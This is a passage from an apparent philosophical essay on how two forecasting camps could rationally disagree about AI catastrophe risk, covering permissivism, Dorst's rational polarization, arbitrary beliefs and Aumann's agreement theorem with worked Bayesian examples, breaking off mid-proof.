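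Pettigrew therefore puts the attitude to risk into the choice of priors, which people make before they have any probabilities to average with. One rule for such choices gives a weight λ to the best outcome and 1 − λ to the worst. For a credence q of at least 50%, the best outcome is that the claim is true, so the weighted Brier penalty is

λ(1 − q)² + (1 − λ)q².

This is the formula for an expected penalty with λ in place of the person's credence. If λ is above a half, the penalty is therefore smallest at q = λ and, by symmetry, at q = 1 − λ, so someone with a λ of 0.8 may start at either 80% or 20%. Cautious people, with λ at a half or below, should start at 50%. If a range of attitudes to risk is rational, so is a range of priors, and irrational people are those whose priors could come only from attitudes too extreme to be reasonable.

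Pettigrew's account explains how rational people could differ, but it also makes their rationality weaker evidence for either view. If the camps' priors differ only because their members have different appetites for risk, those appetites would presumably be the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so a camp's choice of prior would not be evidence about the danger.

In *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection*, Palmira defends a more general link between rationality and truth, arguing that a permissive method of forming beliefs is valuable because it avoids credences that some alternative is certain to beat in accuracy. Expected accuracy depends on whose credences are used to calculate it, but this advantage doesn't. Both camps have it if they are coherent, so it doesn't favour either.

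In *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, Schoenfield (2018) turns the challenge against uniqueness. She imagines a prehistoric village whose members already form beliefs in ways they think lead to accuracy, such as trusting experts and preferring simple theories. These habits rule out many credences, but for some claims they leave more than one. A missionary from 2017 arrives with pills that give people the uniquely rational credences. The village chief wants to be accurate and asks why the pills would help.

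The missionary answers that, under a strictly proper rule, a perfectly rational person expects the rational credences to be the most accurate. The chief objects that a rational person with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.6 to be more accurate than any other number, but may not be certain that 0.6 is the rational credence. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman can be certain that Superman can fly without being certain that Clark Kent can. Immodesty applies only to comparisons with specific numbers, not with a credence described as "whatever credence is uniquely rational". Defenders of uniqueness therefore need a separate argument that the credence their view requires is likely to be accurate. Schoenfield thinks permissivists have an easier task, because they can use "rational" for whatever fits the ways of thinking they already expect to lead to the truth.

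Horowitz and Dogramaci answer that the purpose of calling a belief rational is to recommend it to anyone with the same evidence. They argue that people who form beliefs in the same way can trust each other's conclusions without checking all the evidence themselves, and that recommending both a 40% and a 60% forecast on the same evidence would undermine that trust. Schoenfield replies that permissivists can send the same signals by saying "required", "irrational" or "permitted but not required". She suspects that much of the dispute is verbal, because two people with the same credences about rain or AI should make the same decisions even if only one accepts uniqueness.

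The meaning of "rational" does affect what we would learn from being told that both camps are rational. Someone who shares Horowitz and Dogramaci's usage and calls the sceptics rational is recommending their way of forming beliefs, and should find it awkward to ignore the beliefs it produces. On Schoenfield's usage, the speaker is saying only that their own ways of pursuing accuracy don't rule out the sceptics' way of forming beliefs.

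Immodesty doesn't settle whether uniqueness is true. Someone at 20% expects 10% to be less accurate because they already hold 20%, so their expectation isn't evidence against permissivism, even if they might struggle to see 10% as permitted too. Immodesty explains how people can stand by their own figure while granting that another is rational, but it doesn't support permissivism, because people who accept uniqueness are immodest too.

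### Losing a reason to dismiss the other camp

Learning that the other camp is rational can still matter if it removes a reason for ignoring its opinion. In an example with invented numbers, your credence in catastrophe is 25%, and you are about to hear whether the sceptics consider the risk high or low. You think there is a 70% chance that they are biased, in which case they have a 90% chance of saying "low" whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If they are unbiased, they have a 30% chance of saying "low" if a catastrophe is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't.

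The sceptics say "low". If a catastrophe is coming, the probability of this answer was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72. If not, it was 0.9. Your new credence is

0.25 × 0.72 ÷ (0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 21%.

You don't move far, because you think the sceptics would probably have said "low" anyway. Then you learn that they are sound. You can now replace 0.72 with 0.3, which gives

0.25 × 0.3 ÷ (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 10%.

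Their soundness is evidence only when combined with their answer. If you had learned that they were sound before they spoke, you would have stayed at 25%, because you thought bias equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Once they have said "low", the probability that they are sound is 30% if no catastrophe is coming and 12.5% if one is. Learning that they are sound therefore divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.4. If you had instead learned that they were biased, you would have gone back to 25%.

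The argument works as well in the other direction. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and has the same doubts about the concerned camp. Its biased members would say "high" with probability 0.9 whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Its sound members would say "high" with probability 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.3 if it isn't.

| What each person has learned | You | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|
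| Nothing yet | 25% | 0.1% |
| The other camp's answer | 21% | 0.125% |
| The answer, and that the other camp is biased | 25% | 0.1% |
| The answer, and that the other camp is sound | 10% | 0.3% |

If you and a sceptic each learn that the other's camp is sound, your credences go from 250 times apart to about 33 times apart. You lower yours and the sceptic raises theirs, because each of you had been discounting the other's camp. An outsider who heard both camps' answers and then learned that both camps were sound would have no reason to change their credence, because the sceptics' answer would divide the odds by three and the concerned camp's would multiply them by three. This assumes that the two answers are independent given the outcome, which is doubtful for people who have read the same arguments.

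None of this happens if "rational" means only coherent. Biased people can be coherent too, so learning that the sceptics' credences obey the laws of probability wouldn't change your suspicion of bias, and your credence would stay at 21%. Learning that the evidence permits their view would change your credence only if people with permitted views tend to give different answers depending on whether a catastrophe is coming. If sound sceptics would say "low" with probability 0.9 in both cases, you would stay at 25% throughout.

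The adversarial collaboration gave its participants some evidence that their opponents were reasonable, but the camps' median credences hardly changed. Some participants may still have suspected a bias that good arguments could hide. Others may have come to see their opponents as reasonable but found their opinions uninformative. Participants who already thought their opponents were reasonable, and knew roughly what they believed, had no reason to change their credences when the discussions confirmed this.

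## How both camps could have reasoned well and still moved apart

Rational people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. This is easy to explain if the two AI camps had different priors or trusted different sources. It is harder to explain how a rational person could know in advance which way their own opinion will move, yet people often seem to.

### When the same news divides people

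If two people agree on how likely a piece of evidence is under each answer to a yes-or-no question, seeing it must move their credences in the same direction. For their credences to move in opposite directions, they have to disagree about something that affects how the evidence bears on the question.

Suppose an AI company might announce that its newest model passed every safety test. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% trusts such tests, and thinks the announcement is 50% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 90% likely if one isn't. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 20% suspects that reckless companies are the quickest to announce success, and thinks the announcement is 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if one isn't. If the company makes the announcement, the sceptic's estimate of the risk falls to 0.07% and the concerned participant's rises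 to 27%.

Neither participant could have expected to move this way. If the company had stayed silent, the sceptic would have risen to 0.6% and the concerned participant would have fallen to 5.9%. If each person averages their two possible results, weighted by how likely they thought each was, the sceptic gets 0.12% and the concerned participant gets 20%, the same credences they started with.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that people can diverge on two questions at once while agreeing exactly about what the evidence means. Suppose someone wonders whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Their credence is 3/8 that liberal policies are best on both, 1/8 that conservative policies are best on both, and 1/4 for each mixture, so their credence in the liberal policy is 5/8 on each issue. An opponent has the reverse credences. Both then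 learn only that the same side is right on both issues, which rules out the mixtures. The first person's credence in the liberal policy rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the opponent's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. If they had learned that different sides were right, both would have moved to 1/2. Danenberg proves that this kind of divergence can persist no matter how much similar evidence arrives.

### Knowing which way you will move

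Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that people can often predict which way they will change their minds. Dorst once owned unread books by Steven Pinker and Thomas Piketty, and could tell that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less so. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion but could predict which one he would form at each university, and choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction.

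The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar pattern with AI. When a company releases a better model, many people who weren't worried about AI risk become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they expected better models, and expected to worry more when they arrived, they should have been more worried already.

All these cases seem to break Reflection, the rule that a person's credence must equal the expected value of their later rational credence. Dorst asks whether breaking it can be rational, and counts an update as rational if it is valuable. An update is valuable if the person has Total Trust in their later rational credences, and so expects them to be at least as accurate and useful as their present ones.

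Dorst's first theorem is that if rational people are always certain which credences are rational, an update is valuable exactly when it obeys Reflection. Anyone who wants to allow rational drift in a foreseeable direction must therefore drop either that certainty or the requirement that updates be valuable. Many earlier models drop the requirement. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall model scientists who trust each other's evidence less the further apart their opinions are. If trust falls fast enough, the scientists can split into groups that permanently hold opposite views. Dorst counts this among the models in which people should expect their updates to make them less accurate.

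Dorst instead drops the assumption that rational people are certain how to respond to their evidence. Evidence is ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. A second theorem shows that Reflection can fail when evidence is ambiguous, even if updating on that evidence is valuable.

### A missing word

Haley wants to know whether a fair coin landed heads. She sees a string of letters with gaps, such as P?A?ET, and has seven seconds to look for an English word that fits. There is one (here, PLANET) if the coin landed heads, and none if it landed tails. Haley expects to find half of the words that exist, so she assigns a probability of 1/2 to there being no word, 1/4 to there being one that she finds, and 1/4 to there being one that she misses.

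On the standard account, Haley learns only whether she found a word. Her credence in heads should be 1 if she did and 1/4 ÷ 3/4, or 1/3, if she didn't. The expected value of her credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is still 1/2.

Dorst thinks this leaves out the hints people may pick up that a word exists even when they can't find it. When they hear the answer, they sometimes feel they should have seen it. In Dorst's model, strings that have a word look "word-like", and Haley should respond to this even though she can't be sure whether a string has that look. If there is a word and she misses it, her rational credence that there is one is therefore 2/3.

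| What happens | Probability | Standard credence in heads | Dorst's credence in heads | Standard Brier penalty | Dorst's Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| A word she misses | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| A word she finds | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Haley knows the coin is fair, but she can expect the rational credence in heads to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58. She also expects it to be much more accurate than her present credence, which has a penalty of 0.25. The rational credence always moves towards the truth, but it moves further when there is a word. On average, it rises by 0.33 if there is one and falls by 0.17 if there isn't.

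Dorst's model describes the credence it is rational for Haley to have, which may differ from the one she actually has. She can know that her credence is 2/3 and still suspect that it should be 1/3, so she can't conclude from her credence that there must be a word.

Haley is still immodest, like Jane after the warning about her tea. With a credence of 2/3, she expects a penalty of 0.222 for her own credence and 0.333 for a credence of 1/3, but only 0.111 for "the rational credence, whatever it is". Members of the AI camps could likewise expect their own credence, 20% or 0.12%, to be more accurate than any other number they could name, while doubting that it is the number their evidence supports.

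### A hundred coins

Suppose Haley does this with 100 coins, and everything goes as she would expect. Fifty strings have words and she finds 25 of them. Her credence in heads is then 1 for 25 coins, 2/3 for another 25 and 1/3 for the other 50. She therefore expects about 58 heads, and is about 97% confident that more than half the coins landed heads, up from 46% when she began. In fact exactly half did, so the claim is false.

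Thomas sees strings for the same coins, but his contain a word only when the coin landed tails. By the same reasoning, he becomes about 97% confident that fewer than half landed heads.

Dorst's main theorem generalises this. With enough coins, Haley can start out near 50% confident that most landed heads and know that every step is valuable for questions about how the coins landed. She can still be almost certain, before she begins, that the series will make her almost certain that most landed heads. She and Thomas will also still disagree after they meet, because each knew from the start where the other would end up and so learns little from hearing the other's opinion.

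This result requires a weaker standard than full value. Suppose Haley is 90% sure that she will end up 90% confident in a claim she now thinks is 50% likely. She must then expect that confidence to be misplaced almost half the time, so she can't value her final credences. Dorst proves that value carries over from step to step, so at least one step in the series can't be fully valuable.

Dorst avoids this problem by having Haley forget the letters after each search but keep her credence. She can then no longer respond to whether the string looked word-like, so it is rational for her to keep that credence, and she stops wondering whether it should be 1/3 or 2/3. The next search can then be valuable too. Nobody who might forget something can fully value their later credences, but Dorst argues that it is rational to forget details one has no reason to care about. His weaker standard requires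 each step to be valuable only for the question that matters, which here is how the coins landed.

Dorst conjectures that the drift would be impossible if each step also had to be valuable for the question of which credences about the coins are rational. People who think Haley should care about that question too can accept the mathematics and still deny that her final opinion is rational.

### Words and marbles

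To test whether ambiguity makes people's opinions diverge, Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant got evidence about four coin tosses. "Headsers" could get conclusive evidence only of heads, and "Tailsers" only of tails. Some participants searched for words, as Haley and Thomas do, and others saw a marble drawn from an urn. For Headsers, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and no black marbles if it landed tails. A black marble proves heads. A marble of another colour is weak but unambiguous evidence of tails, because credence in heads should clearly fall to 1/3.

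| Average final credence in heads | Headsers | Tailsers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was more than three times as large with word searches. Five of Dorst's six preregistered predictions succeeded. The sixth failed because Headsers who searched for words were not significantly more confident of heads than Headsers who saw marbles.

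The support for the model itself is weaker. The model implies that people who miss a word should be more confident that one exists than people whose string has none. Among participants who reported finding nothing, the two groups' average confidence was 42% and 39%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Many who reported finding a word weren't sure there was one, so Dorst also tried counting a word as found only if the participant was completely confident. The averages were then 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but Dorst had not planned that analysis in advance.

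It is also unclear whether the participants gained the accuracy that would make their predictable divergence rational. Dorst reports that the Brier penalty for the Headsers' average credences fell from 0.25 to 0.167, but averaging the credences hides how widely individual answers varied. The standard deviations Dorst gives imply that the average penalty for an individual's answer was about 0.249 in both word-search groups, barely better than if everyone had stayed at 50%.

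### Objections to rational drift

A forum post, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends the standard account by arguing that the ambiguity belongs in Haley's prior. She can have a credence in every combination of what is true and what she might notice, including a vague impression that the string looks like a word. Suppose she would get this impression in 2/3 of the cases where she misses a word, and in 1/3 of the cases where there is none. If she finds nothing, her credence should then be 1/2 with the impression and 1/5 without it. Her expected credence is

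1/4 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/2,

and the drift has gone. The post accepts that people's opinions do drift in practice, because nobody can keep track of so many credences, but treats this as a failure of rationality.

Dorst anticipates this reply and objects that it assumes Haley can always tell whether she had the impression. The standard account requires that anyone who can respond to a difference at all can detect it with certainty. Carr's unmarked clock is a counterexample if Jane's beliefs should depend on the hand's exact position even though she can't tell what it is. The dispute is therefore about whether rational people always know what their evidence is.

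A commenter on the post tries to show that the drift exposes Haley to a sure loss. With the model's numbers, Haley would sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents. She also expects to value a ticket that pays $1 on tails at about 42 cents after the search. Someone who could buy both at those prices now would pay 92 cents for a guaranteed dollar. But Haley has no reason to sell the second ticket for 42 cents now, because she still thinks tails is 50% likely. Dorst's guarantee against sure losses covers bets whose terms are fixed in advance, and she would refuse these terms at her present credences. Someone replying to the comment anticipates this refusal and asks why anyone would decline to sell something for more than they expect it to be worth to them shortly afterwards. Haley could answer that she expects her later credences to lean towards heads and still be more accurate, but defenders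 of Reflection think it is irrational to expect this.

In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper argues that it can't be rational to be unsure what is rational, because such uncertainty leads to at least a mild form of akrasia, a conflict between what people believe and what they think they should believe. For example, when Haley's credence is 2/3, the expected value of the rational credence is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.56. Her credence is therefore higher than her own best estimate of what it should be.

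In *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), Dorst accepts this consequence and argues that the two need not match. Dorst explains in a 2020 survey of higher-order evidence that a rule requiring them to match would make it always irrational to be unsure what is rational. That would be hard to accept, since people who are short of sleep seem right to doubt their own arithmetic. Skipper thinks it is less of a problem than it looks, because people who are certain what they should believe can still respond to evidence of their mistakes.

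Even if ambiguous evidence is possible, it can make people less accurate. The survey uses a simpler unmarked clock, with a single hand that points to one of twelve hours. An observer who glances at it can tell the hour only to within one either way. If the hand points to 2, they should give a credence of 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3, and so 2/3 to an odd number. If it points to 3, they should give 2/3 to an even number. They will lean the wrong way wherever the hand is, and would do better not to look before betting on odd or even. A defence of either AI camp would therefore have to show that its evidence was more like Haley's.

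### Searching for flaws in arguments about AI

Dorst's model is only a hypothesis when applied to AI risk, and no known study has directly tested it on opinions about AI. The hypothesis is that looking for a flaw in a long argument is like looking for a missing word. In MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree*, Dorst explains that finding a flaw in a study is clear evidence against it, while failing to find one can be ambiguous, because the study may be sound or the reader may have missed something.

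*Rational Polarization* includes an example whose numbers would fit a concerned participant with a 25% credence in catastrophe. Suppose they examine an argument for catastrophe that they think is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Their credence would be 30% if they knew the argument was sound and 20% if they knew it was flawed. They think they have a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and they should respond to the search as Haley does. Their rational credence is then 20% if they find a flaw, 23.3% if they miss one and 26.7% if there is none. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 24.2%, so they can expect to become slightly less worried. Someone who searched for flaws in a reassuring argument could expect to become more worried.

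The two camps might have good reasons to look for flaws in different arguments. Dorst argues that people learn more by examining the arguments whose flaws they are better at finding, which are usually the ones they disagree with. A superforecaster might be quick to spot the weak step in a long prediction, and a safety researcher might be quick to spot what a plan for controlling AI leaves out. In Dorst's simulations, two groups moved apart even though they always chose the search they expected to improve their accuracy most.

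Thomas Kelly agrees that examining surprising evidence more closely can be rational, but he argues that people who know they do this should allow for it. They shouldn't be surprised to find flaws mostly on the side where they look, and when they look hard and find none, they should move towards the argument. On Kelly's view, a sceptic who knows about their own habits can't expect to drift. Dorst thinks they can, because they won't always know how much a failed search should count.

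Reading without looking for flaws could have the opposite effect. Dorst's survey suggests that good arguments spread on their merits, but bad ones spread because they seem good, which makes them harder to recognise. Suppose a reader should be 80% confident that an argument is good if it is good, and 40% confident if it is bad. A reader who starts at 50% can then expect to end at 60%. People would therefore drift towards or away from concern about AI risk, depending on whether they mostly hear arguments for it or replies to those arguments.

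These effects are small. If every search lowered the expected credence by the same proportion as in the example above, lowering it from 25% to 0.12% would take more than 150 searches. The gap between the camps would have to build up over years. The camps didn't move further apart during the adversarial collaboration, and if anything they moved slightly closer. Dorst's model allows for this, because it predicts that people who discuss particular facts will mostly agree about them. They keep their overall opinions because these rest on far more evidence than anyone can recall or discuss in a few weeks.

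Different priors, such as those behind the camps' choices of precedent, would explain their figures just as well, even if the evidence were unambiguous. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign people to look for flaws in arguments for or against AI risk, and ask them beforehand which way they expected their views to move.

### Keeping a belief after learning how it arose

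At the start, Haley would agree to the first search but not to the whole series, because she expects the series to make her less accurate about whether most coins landed heads. Yet after each search, she wants to do the next one. Dorst describes an old friend's opinions in similar terms: "the steps reasonable, but the destination wrong".

An outsider can learn very little from Haley's final confidence, since she would probably have become confident whether or not most coins landed heads. The number of words she found is much better evidence. She expected to find half of those that existed and found 25, so there were probably about 50. Before the searches began, she should have trusted this count more than the opinion she expected to end up with. Dorst replies that by the end she has no rational way to lower her confidence. She can't tell which of her credences are too high, and she expects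 to lose accuracy by lowering any of them. But someone who expected the drift could decide in advance to rely on the count.

Haley and Thomas could also reduce their disagreement by comparing the words they found. Dorst notes that the disagreement would disappear if they knew each other's exact opinions and it was common knowledge that both had been rational. They stay apart because they lack that knowledge. Two camps that disagreed for this reason could therefore both be rational without being able to establish that they were.

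Dorst's example is the belief that guns make people less safe, which he holds and some of his old friends reject. He isn't willing to give it up, and thinks it would be incoherent to keep it while calling it irrational. He also thinks it would be special pleading to say that only his friends were irrational, since his own path was at least as predictable as theirs. If the steps on both sides were rational, he can admit that his belief was predictable, keep it, and respect his friends. He claims to have shown only that real polarization might be rational.

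A belief's predictable origin therefore doesn't prove that the belief is irrational. This removes one reason for giving it up but provides no reason to think it is true. Both AI camps could defend themselves this way, even one whose earlier self would have expected its present opinion to be badly wrong. To go beyond this defense, a camp would need some reason to think it had been lucky in where it started or in the path it took.

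## Whether a camp may think it was lucky in its starting point

A member of either AI camp might say, "With other colleagues I would hold the other view, yet I expect mine to be the accurate one." This case is not purely hypothetical, given how the adversarial collaboration found its concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely, in what the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $150,000 grant for the project, already counted risks from advanced AI among its focus areas.

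This doesn't show that anyone's colleagues caused their opinion. The organisers chose both groups for the forecasts they had made or seemed likely to make, and people may join a community because they already share its worries. But for both camps, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this could be plain deference, but they think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information.

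### Three claims that can't all be true

Skipper (2022), in *Can Arbitrary Beliefs be Rational?*, calls a belief arbitrary if it was shaped partly by factors that the believer thinks have no bearing on whether it is true. In one example, you believe that the federal police are corrupt, but you realise that you probably wouldn't if you had grown up in a different neighbourhood. Setting aside your beliefs about police corruption, you have no reason to think that growing up in your neighbourhood made you more likely to be right.

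Schoenfield (2023), in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, puts a similar idea in terms of probability. You regard a belief as arbitrary if

P(I come to believe the claim | it is true) = P(I come to believe the claim | it is false),

and the same goes for coming to disbelieve it. In other words, the fact that you hold the belief is no evidence for it.

Skipper argues that three attractive claims are inconsistent:

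- Arbitrary beliefs can be rational.
- Rationality requires immodesty.
- It is irrational to credit yourself with having luckily landed on the accurate view.

The case for the ban on self-credited luck comes from an example by the philosopher Roger White. You have no idea whether some claim is true, and you have two magical pills. One will give you a true belief about the claim and the other a false belief, but you can't tell which is which. You swallow one at random and find yourself believing the claim. You then reason that the pill caused your belief, that the belief is true, and that you must therefore have picked the truth pill. This reasoning is clearly faulty, because if you repeated it with ten claims, you would conclude that you had picked the truth pill every time, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

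Suppose a coin toss decides whether a new researcher works with AI safety researchers, who would leave her with a credence of 20% in catastrophe, or with superforecasters, who would leave her with 0.12%. She would see the same evidence in both places. The coin sends her to the safety researchers. If arbitrary beliefs can be rational, her 20% may be rational, and if rationality requires immodesty, she must expect it to be more accurate than 0.12%. She also knows that the coin toss had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. So she has to conclude that it happened to give her the credence with the better expected score, which sounds much like the reasoning about the pills. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have concluded the same about 0.12%.

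The comparison isn't exact, because the person who takes a pill is sure of being right, while the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that 0.12% will turn out closer to the truth. She only expects a lower penalty on average. But the difference nearly disappears over many questions. Suppose the same toss had set her credence in each of a series of independent risks, at either 20% or 0.12%. Under the Brier score, she would be 62% confident of having the lower total penalty over ten risks. Over a hundred, she would be more than 99% confident, and so almost certain that a single toss had given her the better set of credences.

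Being immodest, she would also have had reason to avoid the toss. Suppose she started at 10.06%, halfway between the camps. She would have expected a Brier penalty of 0.0905 if she kept that credence, and 0.1004 if she let the coin move her to 20% or 0.12%. Schoenfield uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people who care about the truth don't want to form beliefs by chance. Yet once the coin has landed, an immodest researcher prefers the credence it gave her.

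### Luck in evidence and luck in weighing it

Some luck in your starting point gives you no reason to doubt your beliefs. If you had been born in the Stone Age, you wouldn't believe that the earth circles the sun. Skipper points out that this is no reason to doubt it, because you think you have much better evidence now than you would have had then. The case of the police is different because you don't think you would have had worse evidence in the other neighbourhood, only a different opinion.

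Either AI camp could claim to have been lucky in its evidence. A safety researcher may have spent years watching AI systems fail in unexpected ways, and a superforecaster may have seen many dramatic predictions come to nothing. But the camps shared much of their material. Before the discussions, the organisers asked the sceptics to read the *Most Important Century* essays by Holden Karnofsky and other work on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. If either camp thinks the other still lacked crucial evidence after eight weeks, it would have to explain why it couldn't pass that evidence on.

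The remaining difference seems to lie partly in how the camps weigh what they know, such as whether they start from how slowly things usually change or from what happened to large mammals. Following a general rule doesn't make the difference less arbitrary. Skipper imagines a society where the slogan is "Think for yourself!" and citizens give no weight to what other people tell them. A citizen may follow this rule perfectly, yet know that another society would have taught them a different one and have no independent reason to think their own is more reliable. A participant who consistently distrusts long arguments, or consistently trusts them, could be in the same position.

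### Giving up immodesty

One response is to deny that rationality always requires immodesty, and the best-known reason for denying it comes from imprecise credences. Skipper discusses Schoenfield's suggestion that people who learn that irrelevant influences shaped their opinion tend to move to an imprecise credence. A participant might move from 20% to a range of 0.12% to 20%. Since such ranges aren't immodest, the participant might then be able to return to an exact figure without expecting to lose accuracy.

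Skipper answers that a participant who returns to an exact figure must again think they were lucky. Suppose the participant settles on 20% again. Exact credences are still immodest relative to each other, so the participant now expects 20% to be more accurate than 0.12%. But they had no accuracy-based reason to pick 20% from the range, so they must think they were lucky to pick it. They could avoid this by keeping the range, but then they would no longer hold their camp's figure.

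Giving up immodesty for exact credences too would have a worse consequence. If accuracy were measured by absolute distance from the truth, for example, someone with a credence of 50% would expect a penalty of 0.5 whether they kept it or let a coin toss move it to 80% or 20%. They would have no accuracy-based reason to refuse to form beliefs by tossing coins.

### Accepting the luck

Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that it is sometimes reasonable to say "I got lucky". In his version of G. A. Cohen's story, a coin toss sends a student to Oxford, where he forms an opinion he would have rejected at Harvard.

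Elga thinks the right response depends on how the universities influence their students. If both teach the same standards of reasoning, but students break them by trusting famous local professors too much, the student has evidence that he has reasoned badly by his own standards. He should then become less confident, like a pilot who may be short of oxygen. If the universities teach different fundamental standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga says that learning about the coin gives the student no special reason to doubt his reasoning. He may keep his opinion and be glad that he went to Oxford.

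Much therefore depends on how a community affects its members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe in the danger, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. If this motive makes them accept arguments that their own standards would reject, they should lower their credences even on Elga's view. Superforecasters should likewise revise theirs if they dismissed good arguments to protect a reputation for not being alarmist.

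Elga's main argument uses twins, Jack and Jill. When they were infants, their parents tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill got the first treatment and believes in God. The treatments affect the twins' final judgements even after they have taken the treatments into account. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement while thinking that a coin toss had determined it, Jill could never reasonably believe that her parents did this, even after watching a video of the toss. Elga finds this absurd, because whatever Jill ends up thinking about God, she should accept that the coin toss partly explains it.

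This shows that Jill can reasonably believe in the coin's influence. It's less clear that her opinion about God is then rational, because a critic could say the treatment has made her unable to respond properly to the news.

Elga admits that the appeal to luck sounds weak in other cases. Suppose you learn that a coin toss last night decided whether to put your brain in a vat and feed it the experiences you would have had anyway. You can't just assume you were lucky and escaped. Elga's explanation is that people can correct for how things look, as drivers do with a side mirror that makes cars seem further away, but can't set aside all their judgements at once. Someone can, however, set aside the assumption that the world changes slowly, or a comparison with extinct mammals, while relying on their other beliefs, so the camps seem more like the drivers than like Jill in this respect.

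Elga also tries to explain why these cases are so unsettling. The student may reason that he had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view and has no independent reason to think he avoided it, so he shouldn't be confident that he did. General scepticism rests on the same inference from "no independent reason" to "no good reason", since nobody has independent proof that their whole way of thinking is sound. Elga concludes that the coin toss makes an old worry more vivid but no stronger.

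Schechter disagrees in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*. Suppose there are many coherent sets of standards, only one is correct, and God gave you yours. You might think God chose the correct set out of kindness, or that he chose by tossing coins. You have no independent reason to trust your standards in either case, but the coin tosses are much more unsettling. Schechter thinks this is because God's kindness would explain why you got things right, while the coin tosses suggest that nothing explains it.

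People's ordinary standards favour theories that explain striking facts over theories that treat them as accidents. It would be striking if you were reliable about a difficult subject by accident. Learning that an irrelevant factor gave you your standards therefore gives you reason to doubt your reliability, and with it your opinions on that subject. If you ignored what you had learned, you would break your own standards, even if you had followed them perfectly until then. Schechter leaves open whether people can rationally doubt their most fundamental rules, but a choice between historical precedents is hardly one of those.

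Schechter adds that Elga's view would have large consequences in other areas of philosophy. One well-known objection to the idea that mathematics describes an abstract realm is that nobody could explain how people came to have reliable beliefs about such a realm. If people could simply call themselves lucky, this objection would have no force, and neither would similar arguments about morality.

Skipper instead objects that Elga accepts self-credited luck because he already accepts that arbitrary beliefs can be rational and that people should be immodest. Someone still deciding which of the three claims to reject needs a separate reason to accept such luck. At a minimum, they need an explanation of why reasoning like the pill-taker's seems so irrational if it sometimes isn't.

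### Denying that arbitrary beliefs are rational

Skipper leans towards rejecting the claim that arbitrary beliefs can be rational, without claiming to have shown that this is the best answer. This answer conflicts least with common sense, but there are two arguments against it.

The argument from permissivism applies to anyone who thinks that the evidence permits both 20% and 0.12%, that a person can know this, and that only the credence a person already holds makes one figure seem more accurate than the other. Whichever figure that person adopts will be permitted but arbitrary. They could resist this conclusion by saying that some permitted views are better than others. For example, a concerned participant might call the sceptics' figure permissible but less carefully reasoned, though this would be awkward because the median sceptic spent more than twice as long on the project.

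The other argument is that nobody can defend their most basic standards without relying on those standards. If that made every resulting belief irrational, hardly anyone could rationally believe anything. This problem is smaller for the two camps, because they share many standards and could use these to examine the ones they dispute.

To reject arbitrary beliefs, the researcher whose colleagues were chosen by a coin toss must find a credence she would hold however the coin landed. She would then have no luck to explain. But this requirement doesn't determine whether that credence should be 20%, 0.12% or something else.

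### When people cannot agree to disagree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree under certain conditions. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the result as follows. People who update by the standard rule must have equal credences if they have the same prior and if their present credences and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

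Suppose Nadia and Owen both start with a credence of 10% in catastrophe, and each privately sees the result of a different safety test. A worrying result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and a reassuring result is three times as likely if one isn't. Nadia sees a worrying result and raises her credence to 25%, while Owen sees a reassuring one and lowers his to 3.6%. When they tell each other their credences, each can work out what the other saw. The two results cancel out, and both return to 10%.

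The general proof uses an average. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them, and suppose this includes the fact that Nadia's credence is a and Owen's is b. Nadia may have any of several bodies of private information consistent with M, but her credence is a in every case, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. Her prior must therefore give

P(catastrophe | M) = a,

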